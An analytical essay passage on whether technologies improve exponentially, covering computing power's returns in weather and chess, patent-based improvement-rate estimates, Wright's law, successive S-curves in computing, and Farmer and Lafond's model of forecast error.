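In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) asked how much industries gain from such growth. They studied chess and Go, where a program's strength is easy to measure, as well as weather prediction, protein folding (predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) and oil exploration. For each field, they estimated how much computing power the leading programs or organisations had used over the years. For weather, they looked at the supercomputers of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. They then compared computing power with a measure of results, such as a chess program's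 rating or the error in a temperature forecast.

Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. For extrapolation, the shape of the relationship matters more than this share. Economists usually assume a power law, P = k·C^α, where P is performance, C is computing power, and k and α are constants. Doubling C then raises P by the same percentage each time, so exponential growth in computing produces exponential growth in performance. Thompson, Ge and Manso instead found that P = a + b·log₁₀ C, which means every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount, b, to performance. Exponential growth in computing then produces linear growth in performance.

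MIT News reports that ten times as much computing power makes three-day temperature forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate. An improvement of a full degree would therefore take 1,000 times as much computing power. Reaching that takes 20 years if computing power doubles every two years, and 30 years if it doubles every three. When chips improve more slowly, forecasters have to spend exponentially more money to keep the old pace, which is why Thompson, Ge and Manso worry about progress as Moore's law fades.

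The structure of the problems makes this pattern plausible. A chess program that considers m replies to every move must examine about m^n positions to look n moves ahead, so each extra move multiplies the work by m. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Halving their width, depth and height doubles the detail but creates eight times as many boxes. The model must usually halve its time steps too, which brings the total to 16 times as much work.

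Whether progress is linear, however, depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points twice has improved linearly in Elo, but its odds against its original version have grown exponentially, from even to about ten to one and then to about a hundred to one. The case for linear gains is stronger in weather prediction, because a degree is the same difference in temperature whatever the starting point.

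The 49% to 94% range measures how closely the improvement followed computing power, but two quantities that both rise for decades will follow each other closely even if a third causes much of the rise. Over the same years, programmers wrote better algorithms and forecasters got better satellites. Some of those algorithms would have been useless on slower machines, so there may be no clear way to separate their contribution from that of computing power. The protein-folding result rests on only five data points, and some growth rates differ between the paper's text and its tables. The finding that each gain required a multiple of the previous computing power seems more reliable than the exact share that computing explains.

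### Why lists of exponentials mislead

Much of the data that industries collect never reaches a user. Stephens and colleagues projected that radio telescopes would acquire 25 zettabytes a year by 2025 but that astronomers would store only about one exabyte a year, or one byte in 25,000. The Square Kilometre Array, the radio telescope behind much of that projection, was still under construction in 2025. Particle physicists likewise discard most of their raw data almost as soon as the detectors record it. When a sensor's output grows, most of the added data is therefore discarded, and the archive grows only by what people decide to keep.

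Stored data can also be repetitive or hard to use. The 30 passes over a human genome produce 90 billion bases to determine three billion. Karasikov and colleagues built a compressed index of sequences and estimated that one covering all 67 petabases of public raw reads would need about 223 terabytes, which would fit on a few consumer hard drives costing about $2,500 in total. Their index leaves out some rare sequences, many of them probably errors, but it suggests that the archives hold far less distinct information than their size implies. Such tools can also make an archive much more useful without adding data, because they let researchers search all of it by sequence, when previously they could search the full archive only by its descriptive labels.

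Selection bias is harder to correct for. Writers looking for examples of exponential growth tend to choose fields known for it, after those fields' fastest years. Genomics became a standard example when sequencing output was doubling every seven months, and the European archive's doubling time is now more than six times as long. The two figures measure different things, but a field chosen for an exceptional decade is more likely to slow down afterward than to speed up. Stephens and colleagues chose their four fields because they were already major producers of data, so even a perfect forecast for all four would be weak evidence about industries in general.

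A fairer test would start with a list of industries drawn up for another purpose, such as a statistical office's categories, and look for computing and data series in each one. The list would have to include construction, restaurants and farming as well as genomics and oil. Many of these industries publish no comparable figures, and the gaps are unlikely to be random, because organisations count their data when storage becomes expensive and advertise their computers when the machines are large. Computing and data in the missing industries may still have grown exponentially from a low level. A builder, for example, would have no reason to report that its collection of drawings and site photographs was doubling every two years.

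## How many technologies improve as fast as computing, and why do their curves rise together?

A fairer test would need a list of technologies that nobody chose for their fast growth, and the patent system comes close to providing one. Patent offices classify inventions of every sort, from hair removers to network software. The MIT engineer Christopher Magee and his colleagues have used patents to estimate how fast nearly all technologies improve. They hold that exponential improvement is normal and that only the rates differ. But the computer scientists Denning and Lewis, who described exponential growth at three levels of computing, hold that sustained exponential growth seems to be unique to information technology and its markets.

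Denning and Lewis attribute computing's rapid improvement to the way chips work. A chip consists of a huge number of nearly identical parts, and its performance is the number of steps it computes per second, so doubling the number of parts can roughly double performance. Engineers can fit twice as many parts into the same area by making each part 30% shorter and 30% narrower, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half. Cars can't be improved this way. A car that travelled 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol would be about six doublings better than today's, by their count, and no known technology could achieve that.

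Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, studied the costs of 62 technologies and found that computers improve quickly, but that the shape of their curve is not unusual. The costs of beer production and offshore gas pipelines also fall roughly exponentially, only more slowly.

Part of this disagreement is about speed. Magee's group measures how fast a technology improves by its continuous rate λ, the slope of its line on a logarithmic chart. By this measure, the number of transistors on a processor has grown 36% a year, and the power of combustion engines per kilogram 5.7% a year. Six doublings therefore take 11 years for processors and 73 years for engines. Both lines are straight, but few people would recognize the growth in engine power as exponential from experience. The harder question is whether growth that slow can stay exponential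 for 73 years.

### Rates for 1,757 technologies

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, group 97% of all US patents into 1,757 "domains". A domain contains inventions that serve the same function and use the same scientific principles, so electric motors and combustion engines belong to different domains even though both turn a shaft. According to MIT News, the researchers found the domains by looking for overlaps between the American and international patent classification systems. *Quantitative identification of technological paradigm changes using knowledge persistence*, for example, searches for genome sequencing patents that are in both the international class C12Q and one of three American subclasses, and finds 16,468 from 1971 to 2013.

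Few domains have a long published record of performance, so the researchers infer the other domains' rates of improvement from patent citations. Every patent cites earlier ones, and the citations form a network. A patent is "central" if many of the paths from older inventions to newer ones run through it. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives the centrality of 5.26 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others. To correct for both, the researchers compare each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the network, then rank it among patents filed in the same year.

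For each domain, Singh, Triulzi and Magee average the centrality of the patents that the domain's patents cite. They fit a regression between this average and the measured improvement rates of 30 technologies, then apply the fitted equation to all 1,757 domains. A plausible reason for the link is that a domain built on central patents can borrow ideas from many other fields, but the regression shows only a correlation.

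An older version of the method is easier to work through by hand. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that domains improve faster if their patents are recent and soon attract citations. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, give the equation as

K = −31.1285 + 0.0155 × Y + 0.1406 × C,

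where K is the improvement rate, Y the average year in which the domain's patents appeared and C the average number of citations they received within three years. A domain with an average year of 2000 and three early citations per patent gets a rate of 0.29, or 29% a year. One more early citation per patent would add 14 percentage points. A related measure correlated at 0.76 with the measured rates, which means that it accounted for about 58% of the differences between domains.

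The newer, centrality-based estimates average 19.2% a year, a doubling time of 3.6 years, but a few very fast domains raise this average. Over 60% of the domains improve by less than 12.5% a year and over 82% by less than 25%, so most need more than five and a half years to double. Semiconductors improve by 42.6% a year and double in 1.6 years, while pharmaceuticals improve by 7.1% and take almost ten. Only 201 domains, about one in nine, improve faster than computer chips, and the fastest are mostly kinds of software.

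The estimates at the extremes are less believable. The slowest domain, mechanical treatment of hair and wrinkles, improves by 1.9% a year, so its performance would double in 36 years. The fastest, a branch of network management, has a rate of 228.8%, which would mean almost tenfold improvement every year. None of the 30 technologies used to fit the equation had a measured rate above 65%, so there is little reason to trust the equation at rates so far above that.

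Each domain also counts once, whatever its size, so wrinkle treatment has as much weight as semiconductors. The method assumes that every domain improves exponentially and estimates only the rate, so the 1,757 rates don't test whether growth is exponential. The evidence for the shape of the curves comes from the 30 measured technologies, the 62 cost series that Nagy and colleagues collected, and individual case studies.

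### How well the estimates match the measurements

Triulzi and Magee's data let readers compare the two rates for each of the 30 technologies. The table shows nine of them.

| Technology (what improved) | Measured rate per year | Doubling time | Rate estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication (bandwidth and distance per dollar) | 65.1% | 1.1 years | 37.5% |
| Processors (transistors per chip) | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 43.6% |
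| Computers (calculations per second) | 33.0% | 2.1 years | 102.0% |
| Genome sequencing (bases per dollar) | 29.3% | 2.4 years | 12.4% |
| Solar cells (watts per dollar) | 9.5% | 7.3 years | 16.1% |
| Combustion engines (watts per kilogram) | 5.7% | 12 years | 12.4% |
| Milling machines (power relative to error) | 3.4% | 20 years | 4.2% |
| Electric motors (power per kilogram) | 3.1% | 22 years | 7.7% |
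| Hybrid corn (bushels per acre) | 1.2% | 58 years | 4.8% |

The estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies. That is accurate enough to distinguish optical fibre's rate from that of milling machines, but not to rank two domains with estimates of 15% and 20%. Errors for other technologies are probably larger, because the researchers fitted the equation to these 30.

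Eleven of the 30 technologies had measured rates below 10%, and the estimate is too high for ten of them. If the same is true of other slow domains, the slow majority is even slower than the headline figures indicate. The sample also overrepresents fast-improving technologies. Twelve of the 30, or 40%, improved by more than 25% a year, compared with less than 18% of all domains. Long performance records may be easier to find for technologies that are famous for improving.

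Some of the measured rates are based on very few data points. Triulzi and Magee's files contain 398 observations across all 30 technologies, with only five each for fuel cells and 3D printing. The researchers calculated the slopes using only record-breaking observations. A series of records can never fall, so it will look steadier than the technology's actual progress. The straight lines fit well, explaining between 73% and 99% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence of exponential growth than it would be if the series could fall.

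DNA sequencing is a hard test of the method. Singh, Triulzi and Magee estimate that the enzymatic processing of biological molecules improves 5.6% a year. At that rate, performance would have improved about threefold between 2001 and 2022, but the cost of sequencing a genome fell 190,000-fold. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the estimate comes from a patent class for microorganisms and enzymes (C12N), while sequencing patents are mainly in the class for biological testing (C12Q).

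However, the estimate in the table is only 12.4%, even though it uses patents that the researchers selected for sequencing. The measured rate of 29.3% comes from seven observations ending in 2004, before the new generation of machines. The later fall in cost implies a rate of about 58%, almost five times the estimate. *Quantitative identification of technological paradigm changes using knowledge persistence* notes that inventors never patented most methods of the Sanger era, which may be one reason for the gap. A single rate per domain also cannot capture a change of method as abrupt as the one in 2008.

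### Corn, coal and spacecraft

Slow technologies are the best place to look for exceptions to exponential growth, but in the slowest, exponential and linear growth can be hard to tell apart. Barry and colleagues used patents and field tests in Illinois, Ohio and Kentucky to estimate the yield growth of hybrid corn. Their estimates range from 1.2% to 2.4% a year, or a doubling time of 29 to 58 years. At 1.2%, a field that yields 100 bushels will yield 127 after twenty years. Halfway through, an exponential curve would be at 112.7 bushels and a straight line at 113.5. Weather changes yields by much more than that from one year to the next, so twenty years of harvests cannot show whether the growth is exponential or linear.

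The average American corn yield more than quintupled from 1940 to 2015, which is about 2% a year if the growth was steady. Corn shows how much the patent method depends on patenting habits. Barry and colleagues got an estimate close to the field tests, 1.5% a year, only when they left out patents filed after 2008, when patenting practices in the seed industry changed.

Coal power is a clearer exception, because its progress stopped. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the inflation-adjusted cost of generating a kilowatt-hour in the United States from 1882 to 2006. The cost fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, or by half every 20 years. More than half of the fall came from plants turning a larger share of the coal's energy into electricity. This share, called efficiency, was below 3% in the earliest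 plants. The average reached 32 to 34% around 1960 and stayed there for half a century.

A coal plant's efficiency could not have kept doubling for long. Even a perfect plant would be only three times as efficient as the average one in 2006, and the laws of thermodynamics limit current designs to around 46%. Costs rose by almost 60% between 1970 and 2006, mainly because plants became more expensive to build, partly due to pollution controls. Plants also have to buy coal, whose price has fluctuated for more than a century without a long-term trend, so cheaper construction would only make coal a larger part of the total cost.

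The cost of coal power halved a little over three times before it stopped falling. By Moore's figures, the complexity of chips doubled 16 times between 1959 and 1975 alone. This difference supports Denning and Lewis better than the rates of improvement do. Many technologies can improve exponentially for a time, but one that converts fuel or moves heavy objects may have only a few doublings before it reaches a physical limit, while chips have had room for dozens.

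How fast space technology appears to improve depends on the measure. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, found that the working life of spacecraft sent to other worlds doubled every seven years. Most of that improvement came before the 1990s. For NASA-led missions since about 1990, the doubling time is 17 years. The launch weight of these spacecraft has changed little, so measuring weight would show almost no progress.

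Berleant and colleagues chose lifespan because it was a simple measure that showed a useful trend. This is reasonable if the aim is to find something that can be forecast, but it makes the result poor evidence that space technology as a whole grows exponentially, because anyone who tries enough measures will find one that has doubled regularly.

### Falling costs and growing production

Technologies may improve at very different rates, but many of their curves rise or fall over the same years. One possible explanation requires no contact between industries. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. This relationship is called the experience curve, or Wright's law, and the usual explanation for it is that workers and engineers learn by making things.

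Wright's law does not mention time. But Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that it turns into an exponential in time if production grows exponentially. Let x be cumulative production, the total made so far, and c the cost of one unit. Wright's law is then

c = a · x^(−w),

where a and w are constants. If cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g, then x = x₀ · e^(gt). Substituting this into the first equation gives

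c = a · x₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt).

The first part, a · x₀^(−w), is the starting cost. Cost therefore falls exponentially at the rate w × g, where w determines how much each doubling of experience saves and g is how fast experience grows.

Suppose two products each cost $100 and become 20% cheaper with each doubling of their cumulative production. Then 2^(−w) = 0.8, so w is about 0.32. The first product is new and popular, and its cumulative production doubles every two years. The second sells in a mature market, where the doubling takes six years.

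| Year | Cost if production doubles every two years | Cost if production doubles every six years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 6 | $51 | $80 |
| 12 | $26 | $64 |
| 24 | $7 | $41 |

The first product's cost falls 10.6% a year, halving every 6.2 years, while the second's falls 3.7% a year, halving every 18.6 years. Makers learn exactly as much per unit from both products, but an observer who saw only the two price curves might conclude that the first technology was inherently better suited to rapid progress.

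Nagy and colleagues checked whether real technologies behave this way. For each of their 62 technologies, they measured w directly from cost and cumulative production, using 10 to 39 years of data. They also calculated it from the two exponential trends, dividing the rate at which cost fell by the rate at which production grew. The two values were close in nearly all cases. Production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, though some series were short and noisy. Wright's law therefore forecast costs only slightly better than a simple exponential in time.

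The two rules give nearly the same forecasts, so past data are little help in determining which one describes the cause. Learning may make products cheaper as output grows, or costs may fall for other reasons, such as discoveries elsewhere, and the lower prices may attract more buyers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need technologies whose production fell or suddenly jumped, and Nagy and colleagues had few examples of large falls. They did find that a rule based only on current annual production gave worse short-term forecasts than Wright's law, which suggests that past experience matters in addition to the savings from large-scale production.

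Construction costs for coal plants only partly fit Wright's law, which predicts that costs fall as experience grows. When McNerney and colleagues plotted these costs against time, a gap in the data separated the costs of the 1980s from those after 1999. When they plotted them against the number of units built, the two groups lay next to each other, as expected if cost depends on experience rather than time. But contrary to Wright's law, costs had doubled between 1970 and 1987 while experience kept growing.

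### Computing as a shared input

Industries also learn from the same sources and buy the same inputs. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, propose a model in which inventors combine existing ideas into new ones. The Wright brothers, for example, learned from riding bicycles that a pilot must constantly balance an aircraft, and got the idea of steering with the wingtips from watching birds. Each new idea adds to the stock available for further combinations, so the stock grows in proportion to its size, and therefore exponentially. In the model, all technologies improve exponentially because they all draw on this stock.

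In Basnet and Magee's model, two features make the rates differ. The first is that in some products, a change to one part forces changes to many others, which slows improvement. Machines that carry power have this problem more than chips do, because their parts must withstand each other's forces and heat. The second is how strongly performance depends on the dimensions engineers can improve. If they improve a dimension by 10% a year, performance rises by 10% a year if it is proportional to that dimension, but by 33% if it is proportional to its cube. The model fits the broad pattern that chips improve quickly and motors slowly, but it was built to explain that pattern, so it still needs tests on other data.

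Computing is a more concrete link between industries. It is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in them. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles and needs a computer to turn them into an image. CT scanners improved at a measured rate of 37% a year and MRI scanners at 48%, close to the rates for chips. Electric motors and milling machines, which depend much less on computing for their basic operation, improved by about 3% a year.

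One exception to this pattern is LED lamps, which improved by 36% a year although they do no computing. They are made of semiconductors, so they may have gained from the same materials and manufacturing methods as chips. In that case, the common cause would be knowledge of semiconductors, and progress in computing would be only one of its results.

How much an industry gains from cheaper computing depends on how much of its budget goes to computing. If the price of computing falls by 30% in a year and nothing else changes, a company that spends 40% of its budget on computing saves 12%, while a company that spends 2% saves 0.6%. Costs fall for the same reason at both companies, but only the first would see a steep decline. The effect on results can be weaker still. Thompson, Ge and Manso found that exponential growth in computing produced only linear improvement in weather forecasts.

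Other industries also help computing improve, because their purchases pay for better chips. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, so it rises 32-fold in 20 years. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, it grows 1,024-fold in the same time. A factory that makes the same number of chips would then cost 1/32 as much per component.

To pay for such factories, total sales must also grow 32-fold in 20 years, or by 19% a year, if chip prices and the number of factories stay the same. Cheaper computing creates new uses, and the people who buy chips for those uses then finance the next factory. For example, people who bought graphics chips for games helped pay for the early development of the AI chips that laboratories now use. The industry can delay the need for more customers by having fewer companies build advanced factories, but only until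 one company is left.

This loop can also slow all the curves together. If several large industries stopped buying more computing, chipmakers would have less money for the next factory, and computing would improve more slowly for everyone else. Likewise, a boom in some industries can benefit others that have no part in it, because it helps fund new chip factories.

### How much several curves can prove

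If chips, disks, DNA sequencing and medical scanners all depend on advances in semiconductors, their exponential curves are closer to four measurements of the same advance than to four separate signs that technology in general is growing exponentially. People often present such curves as if each one confirmed the others.

If n observations all correlate with each other at ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations. Ten curves whose departures from the general trend correlate at 0.5 therefore provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent curves. A hundred provide as much as 1.98, and adding more would never bring the total above two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured ρ for the technologies in these lists. But even a modest correlation makes a long list much weaker evidence.

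The patent estimates have the same problem. All 1,757 come from one equation fitted to 30 technologies, so a mistake in the equation would shift many of them together.

Measuring the correlation between two of the curves over time also doesn't help explain why they rise together, because any two steady exponentials correlate perfectly on a logarithmic scale. Corn yields growing by 1.2% a year would correlate perfectly with transistor counts growing by 36% a year, even if computers had no effect on farming.

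Departures from the trend are more informative about whether computing drives another technology. If it does, a sudden improvement in chips should speed up that technology some time later, and a slowdown should hold it back. Sequencing costs fell most steeply in 2008, when laboratories switched to a new way of reading DNA, so the timing had more to do with chemistry and instruments than with a jump in chip performance. More recently, sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year, while the growth of the European sequence archive has slowed to 20%. Computing may well be necessary for both sequencing and the archive, but it did not determine how fast sequencing costs fell or the archive grew.

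The cost of coal power had been falling for decades before companies could buy a computer, and Wright found his rule in the aircraft factories of the 1930s. Growing markets and shared ideas must have been enough to lower costs in those industries without computers. Computing probably sped up some later improvements, especially in imaging and communications, but simultaneous improvement across many technologies is not by itself evidence that computing caused it.

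## Does one technology take over from another, and how far can the curves be extrapolated?

The efficiency of American coal plants stopped improving around 1960, while chips went on improving for decades. One explanation is that whenever one computing technology neared its limits, engineers moved to another that still had room to improve. The resulting exponential curve spans a sequence of technologies, so anyone who extends it assumes that the next one will arrive in time to continue the trend.

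### How S-curves add up to an exponential

An S-curve starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve,

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where P is performance, K is the ceiling, r is the continuous growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the year in which performance reaches half the ceiling. At any moment, performance grows at the rate r × (1 − P/K). A technology at 5% of its ceiling still grows at 95% of its original rate. At half its ceiling it grows at half that rate, and at 90% of its ceiling at a tenth.

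This makes ceilings hard to see in advance. Suppose two technologies started with the same growth rate and have both reached 5 units of performance, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. They now grow at 95% and 99.5% of that original rate, a difference that would be lost in ordinary year-to-year noise. Yet the first can still improve 20-fold and the second 200-fold.

In a hypothetical series of technologies, each has ten times the ceiling of its predecessor and reaches its midpoint five years later. All have r = 1, so each one's performance nearly triples every year at first.

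| Year | Technology A (ceiling 10) | Technology B (ceiling 100) | Technology C (ceiling 1,000) | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 50.0 |
| 13 | 10.0 | 95.3 | 119.2 | 119.2 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 99.3 | 500.0 | 500.0 |

The best available performance grows tenfold every five years, which averages 58% a year (10^(1/5) ≈ 1.58), or a doubling every year and a half. But growth slows to 20% between years 6 and 7, as technology A nears its ceiling, and jumps to 126% between years 8 and 9, just after B has taken over. On a logarithmic chart covering many generations, these swings would look like ripples around a straight line.

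If each ceiling is R times the previous one and successors arrive every T years, the long-run growth rate is R^(1/T) − 1. This rate doesn't depend on how quickly each technology climbs its own curve. With R = 10 and successors arriving every ten years instead of every five, growth would average 26% a year, because 10^(1/10) is 1.26. Progress would also nearly stop for almost five years in each cycle, from when the old technology reached 95% of its ceiling until the new one overtook it.

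A factor of ten is reasonable for the example, because Andy Grove, who ran Intel, treated a technology that did a job ten times better as a sign that it was time to switch. But the straight line depends on successors arriving at equal intervals and each multiplying the ceiling by the same factor. If the ceilings rose from 10 to 20 to 30 instead, performance would grow linearly rather than exponentially.

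### From relays to AI chips

Kurzweil's graph of computing speed per dollar covers five families of machines: electromechanical calculators, relay computers, vacuum-tube computers, computers built from separate transistors, and computers built from integrated circuits. He expected further shifts to new technologies to keep the curve rising through the twenty-first century.

Denning and Lewis reproduce a version of this graph. According to their caption, speed grew by 14 orders of magnitude from 1900 to 2000, which they equate with a doubling about every 1.3 years. But 14 orders of magnitude in 100 years is 46.5 doublings, or one every 2.15 years. A doubling every 1.3 years would have produced 23 orders of magnitude. The 1.3-year figure does fit their series for the fastest computers, which gained 12 orders of magnitude in 50 years, so they may have copied it from the caption for that series.

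Growth of 14 orders of magnitude in a century averages 38% a year. At that rate, if the five families had each lasted 20 years, each would have raised performance about 630-fold. Their lifetimes actually differed, and growth sped up over the century.

A smaller succession took place within integrated circuits. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter, a method now known as Dennard scaling. Engineers reduce a transistor's length, width and voltage to 0.7 times their former values. The current falls by the same factor, so the transistor's power, which is voltage times current, falls to about half. Its area also falls to about half, so twice as many transistors fit into the same space without giving off more heat. Smaller transistors also switch about 1.4 times as fast. Each generation could therefore do nearly three times as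 much computation with the same area and power.

Clock speed, the rate at which a processor takes its basic steps, rose from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, or 37% a year. But very small transistors leak current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse. As a result, smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power, and faster clocks would have overheated the chips. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz after 2002. At the earlier rate, they would have reached about 1,100 gigahertz by 2020.

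Chipmakers could still fit more transistors onto a chip, so they used them to build several processors, or "cores", side by side. Two cores can do twice the work of one at the same clock speed, but only if the program divides into parts that can run at the same time, as a search through a million photographs does. Programs in which every step needs the result of the previous one therefore gained much less from new chips after the early 2000s.

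AI accelerators, the chips designed for training and running AI models, take this approach much further. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and thousands of these multiplications can happen at once, so designers fill the chip with simple arithmetic units. They also use less precise numbers, with 16, 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32, because AI models still work well with rough arithmetic. Halving the number of bits can roughly double the speed, but this source of growth is an S-curve with a ceiling, since a number needs at least one bit.

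Total calculations per second kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising, but the growth became less useful for programs that don't run well in parallel. An industry that relies on such programs could have seen its own curve flatten while the world's total kept rising.

### Is there always a successor?

Exponential growth cannot go on forever. *What Next?*, a 1999 essay on research goals for computing, illustrates this with bacteria that double every 20 minutes. At that rate, the descendants of a single cell would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. More optimistically, the essay notes that the computing industry had kept doubling for a century by inventing ways around each barrier.

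One of the essay's examples shows that a boom can mislead forecasters. In 1995, the technology writer George Gilder predicted that installed network bandwidth would triple every year, and by 1999 even this looked too cautious. Tripling every year from 1995 to 2007 would have meant growth of about 530,000-fold. Hilbert and López found that two-way telecommunication grew about 180-fold over the longer period from 1986 to 2007. They counted what people sent rather than installed capacity, so unused cables could explain part of the gap, but the forecast would still be little help in predicting traffic.

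Kurzweil goes much further. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how he used the growth of microchips as a template for technological progress in general, and extended it until intelligence spreads from Earth and saturates the universe. He called the Singularity our "destiny". But his five families of technology include only four transitions from one to the next. These make a fifth more plausible, but they cannot establish that a successor will always arrive.

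Kurzweil also identified the families in hindsight, knowing which technologies had succeeded. Designers have studied computers without a central clock since the 1960s, for example, but these have not taken over. The most complete design, the dataflow computer, attracted little commercial interest because its circuits were slower. A graph of the best machines leaves out such candidates, which makes the succession look more reliable than it would have seemed at the time. The boundaries between families are also flexible. Counting multicore chips and AI accelerators as a sixth and seventh family, rather than as late members of the fifth, would change the interval between successors.

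Estimates of how much a technology can still improve are sometimes far too high. Denning and Lewis cite a calculation that components could keep shrinking until about 2036, when they would approach the Compton wavelength of the electron. That length is 0.0024 nanometres, about a hundredth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon, so no transistor made of atoms could be that small.

Magee and his colleagues think the picture of repeated S-curves is misleading. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, they argue that S-curves fit single products, components or companies, but that whole technologies improve exponentially over the long term. They point to Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who found in 1992 that the flattening he saw in individual components was specific to particular firms. Rebecca Henderson likewise found in 1995 that an apparent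 limit in optical photolithography, the printing of circuits onto chips with light, did not last. On this view, one company's product may approach a ceiling while a competitor's moves past it. Short stretches of a noisy exponential can also look like S-curves by chance.

This is a good argument against declaring a technology finished because one product has stopped improving. It is weaker support for Kurzweil's graph. Relays and transistors work on different scientific principles, so they are different technologies even by the definition Magee's group uses. Exponential improvement within each would not ensure that one followed the other. Coal power, whose efficiency has stalled, is also a counterexample.

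Solar power counts as a successor to coal power if the technology is defined as electricity generation. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a 2,330-fold fall. But solar cells started out so expensive that they remained the costlier choice for decades, and coal-fired electricity became more expensive after 1970 while solar was still catching up. A succession like this includes a long period when neither technology makes electricity cheaper, so a buyer would not have seen a smooth exponential fall in price.

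### How quickly forecasts go wrong

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far to trust a forecast that simply extends a trend. They start from the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, written y_t, and assume that

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here μ is the drift, the average change per year, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift, which differs from a straight line with noise around it because shocks accumulate. Suppose a shortage of materials makes solar panels 20% more expensive for a year. If prices follow a fixed line, they should return to it the next year. In a random walk, every later price is 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, so a forecast has to start from the latest price.

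For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the bracket comes from the shocks that accumulate before the forecast date. The τ²/m comes from error in the measured drift, because a small error in the yearly rate adds up over the years. For short records, Farmer and Lafond multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3) because they have to estimate K as well.

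Without this correction, the bracket for a ten-year forecast is 30 when the record has five yearly changes and 13 when it has 33. The typical error is K times the square root of the bracket, so the longer record reduces it from 5.5K to 3.6K. Even an endless record would leave an error of 3.2K, because future shocks can't be predicted from past data. When the forecast covers as many years as the record, future shocks and the limited record contribute equally to the error.

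To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies whose costs had fallen, went back to each possible starting year, and forecast later costs from only the five latest yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with time much as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. A likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a correlation parameter θ, which replaces the bracket with

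[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

θ was set to 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so the model's fit to them partly reflects that choice. Estimates from the individual technologies average only about 0.25, a value the test rejects.

The transistor is a good example because its record covers 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. The drift is −0.50, so the cost falls by 39% a year, and K is 0.24. Over the ten years after the record ends, the logarithm of the cost should change by 10 × −0.50 = −5, a 148-fold fall. The simple bracket is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, and the correction for runs raises it to 22.9. The typical error is therefore 0.24 × √22.9 = 1.15. About 95% of outcomes should be within 1.96 times this, or 2.25, which is a factor of 9.5 either way. This gives a forecast that transistors will become 16 to 1,400 times cheaper.

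The same calculation gives very different ranges for computer memory (DRAM) and solar modules. The last column shows the error in years of average progress.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Central ten-year forecast | 95% range | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 148 times cheaper | 16 to 1,400 times cheaper | ± 4.5 |
| DRAM | 36% | 90 times cheaper | 2.5 to 3,200 times cheaper | ± 8 |
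| Solar modules | 10% | 2.7 times cheaper | From 50% more expensive to 11 times cheaper | ± 14 |

The forecast range for transistors is wider than for solar modules in cost, but narrower in time. The error in years matters more to someone who wants to know when a technology will become cheap enough for a particular use. Solar module prices fall so slowly relative to their shocks that a fairly small error in price can move that date by a decade. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

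When a technology changes rapidly and erratically, a forecast can have an accurate error range and still be almost useless. Farmer and Lafond's 13-year record for DNA sequencing has a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83. Applied from 2015, when a genome cost about $1,000, these values give a central forecast of a 360-fold fall in cost by 2022. The cost only halved. That is well within the 95% range, but the range runs from a more than threefold rise to a fall of several hundred thousandfold, which is too wide for planning a laboratory's budget.

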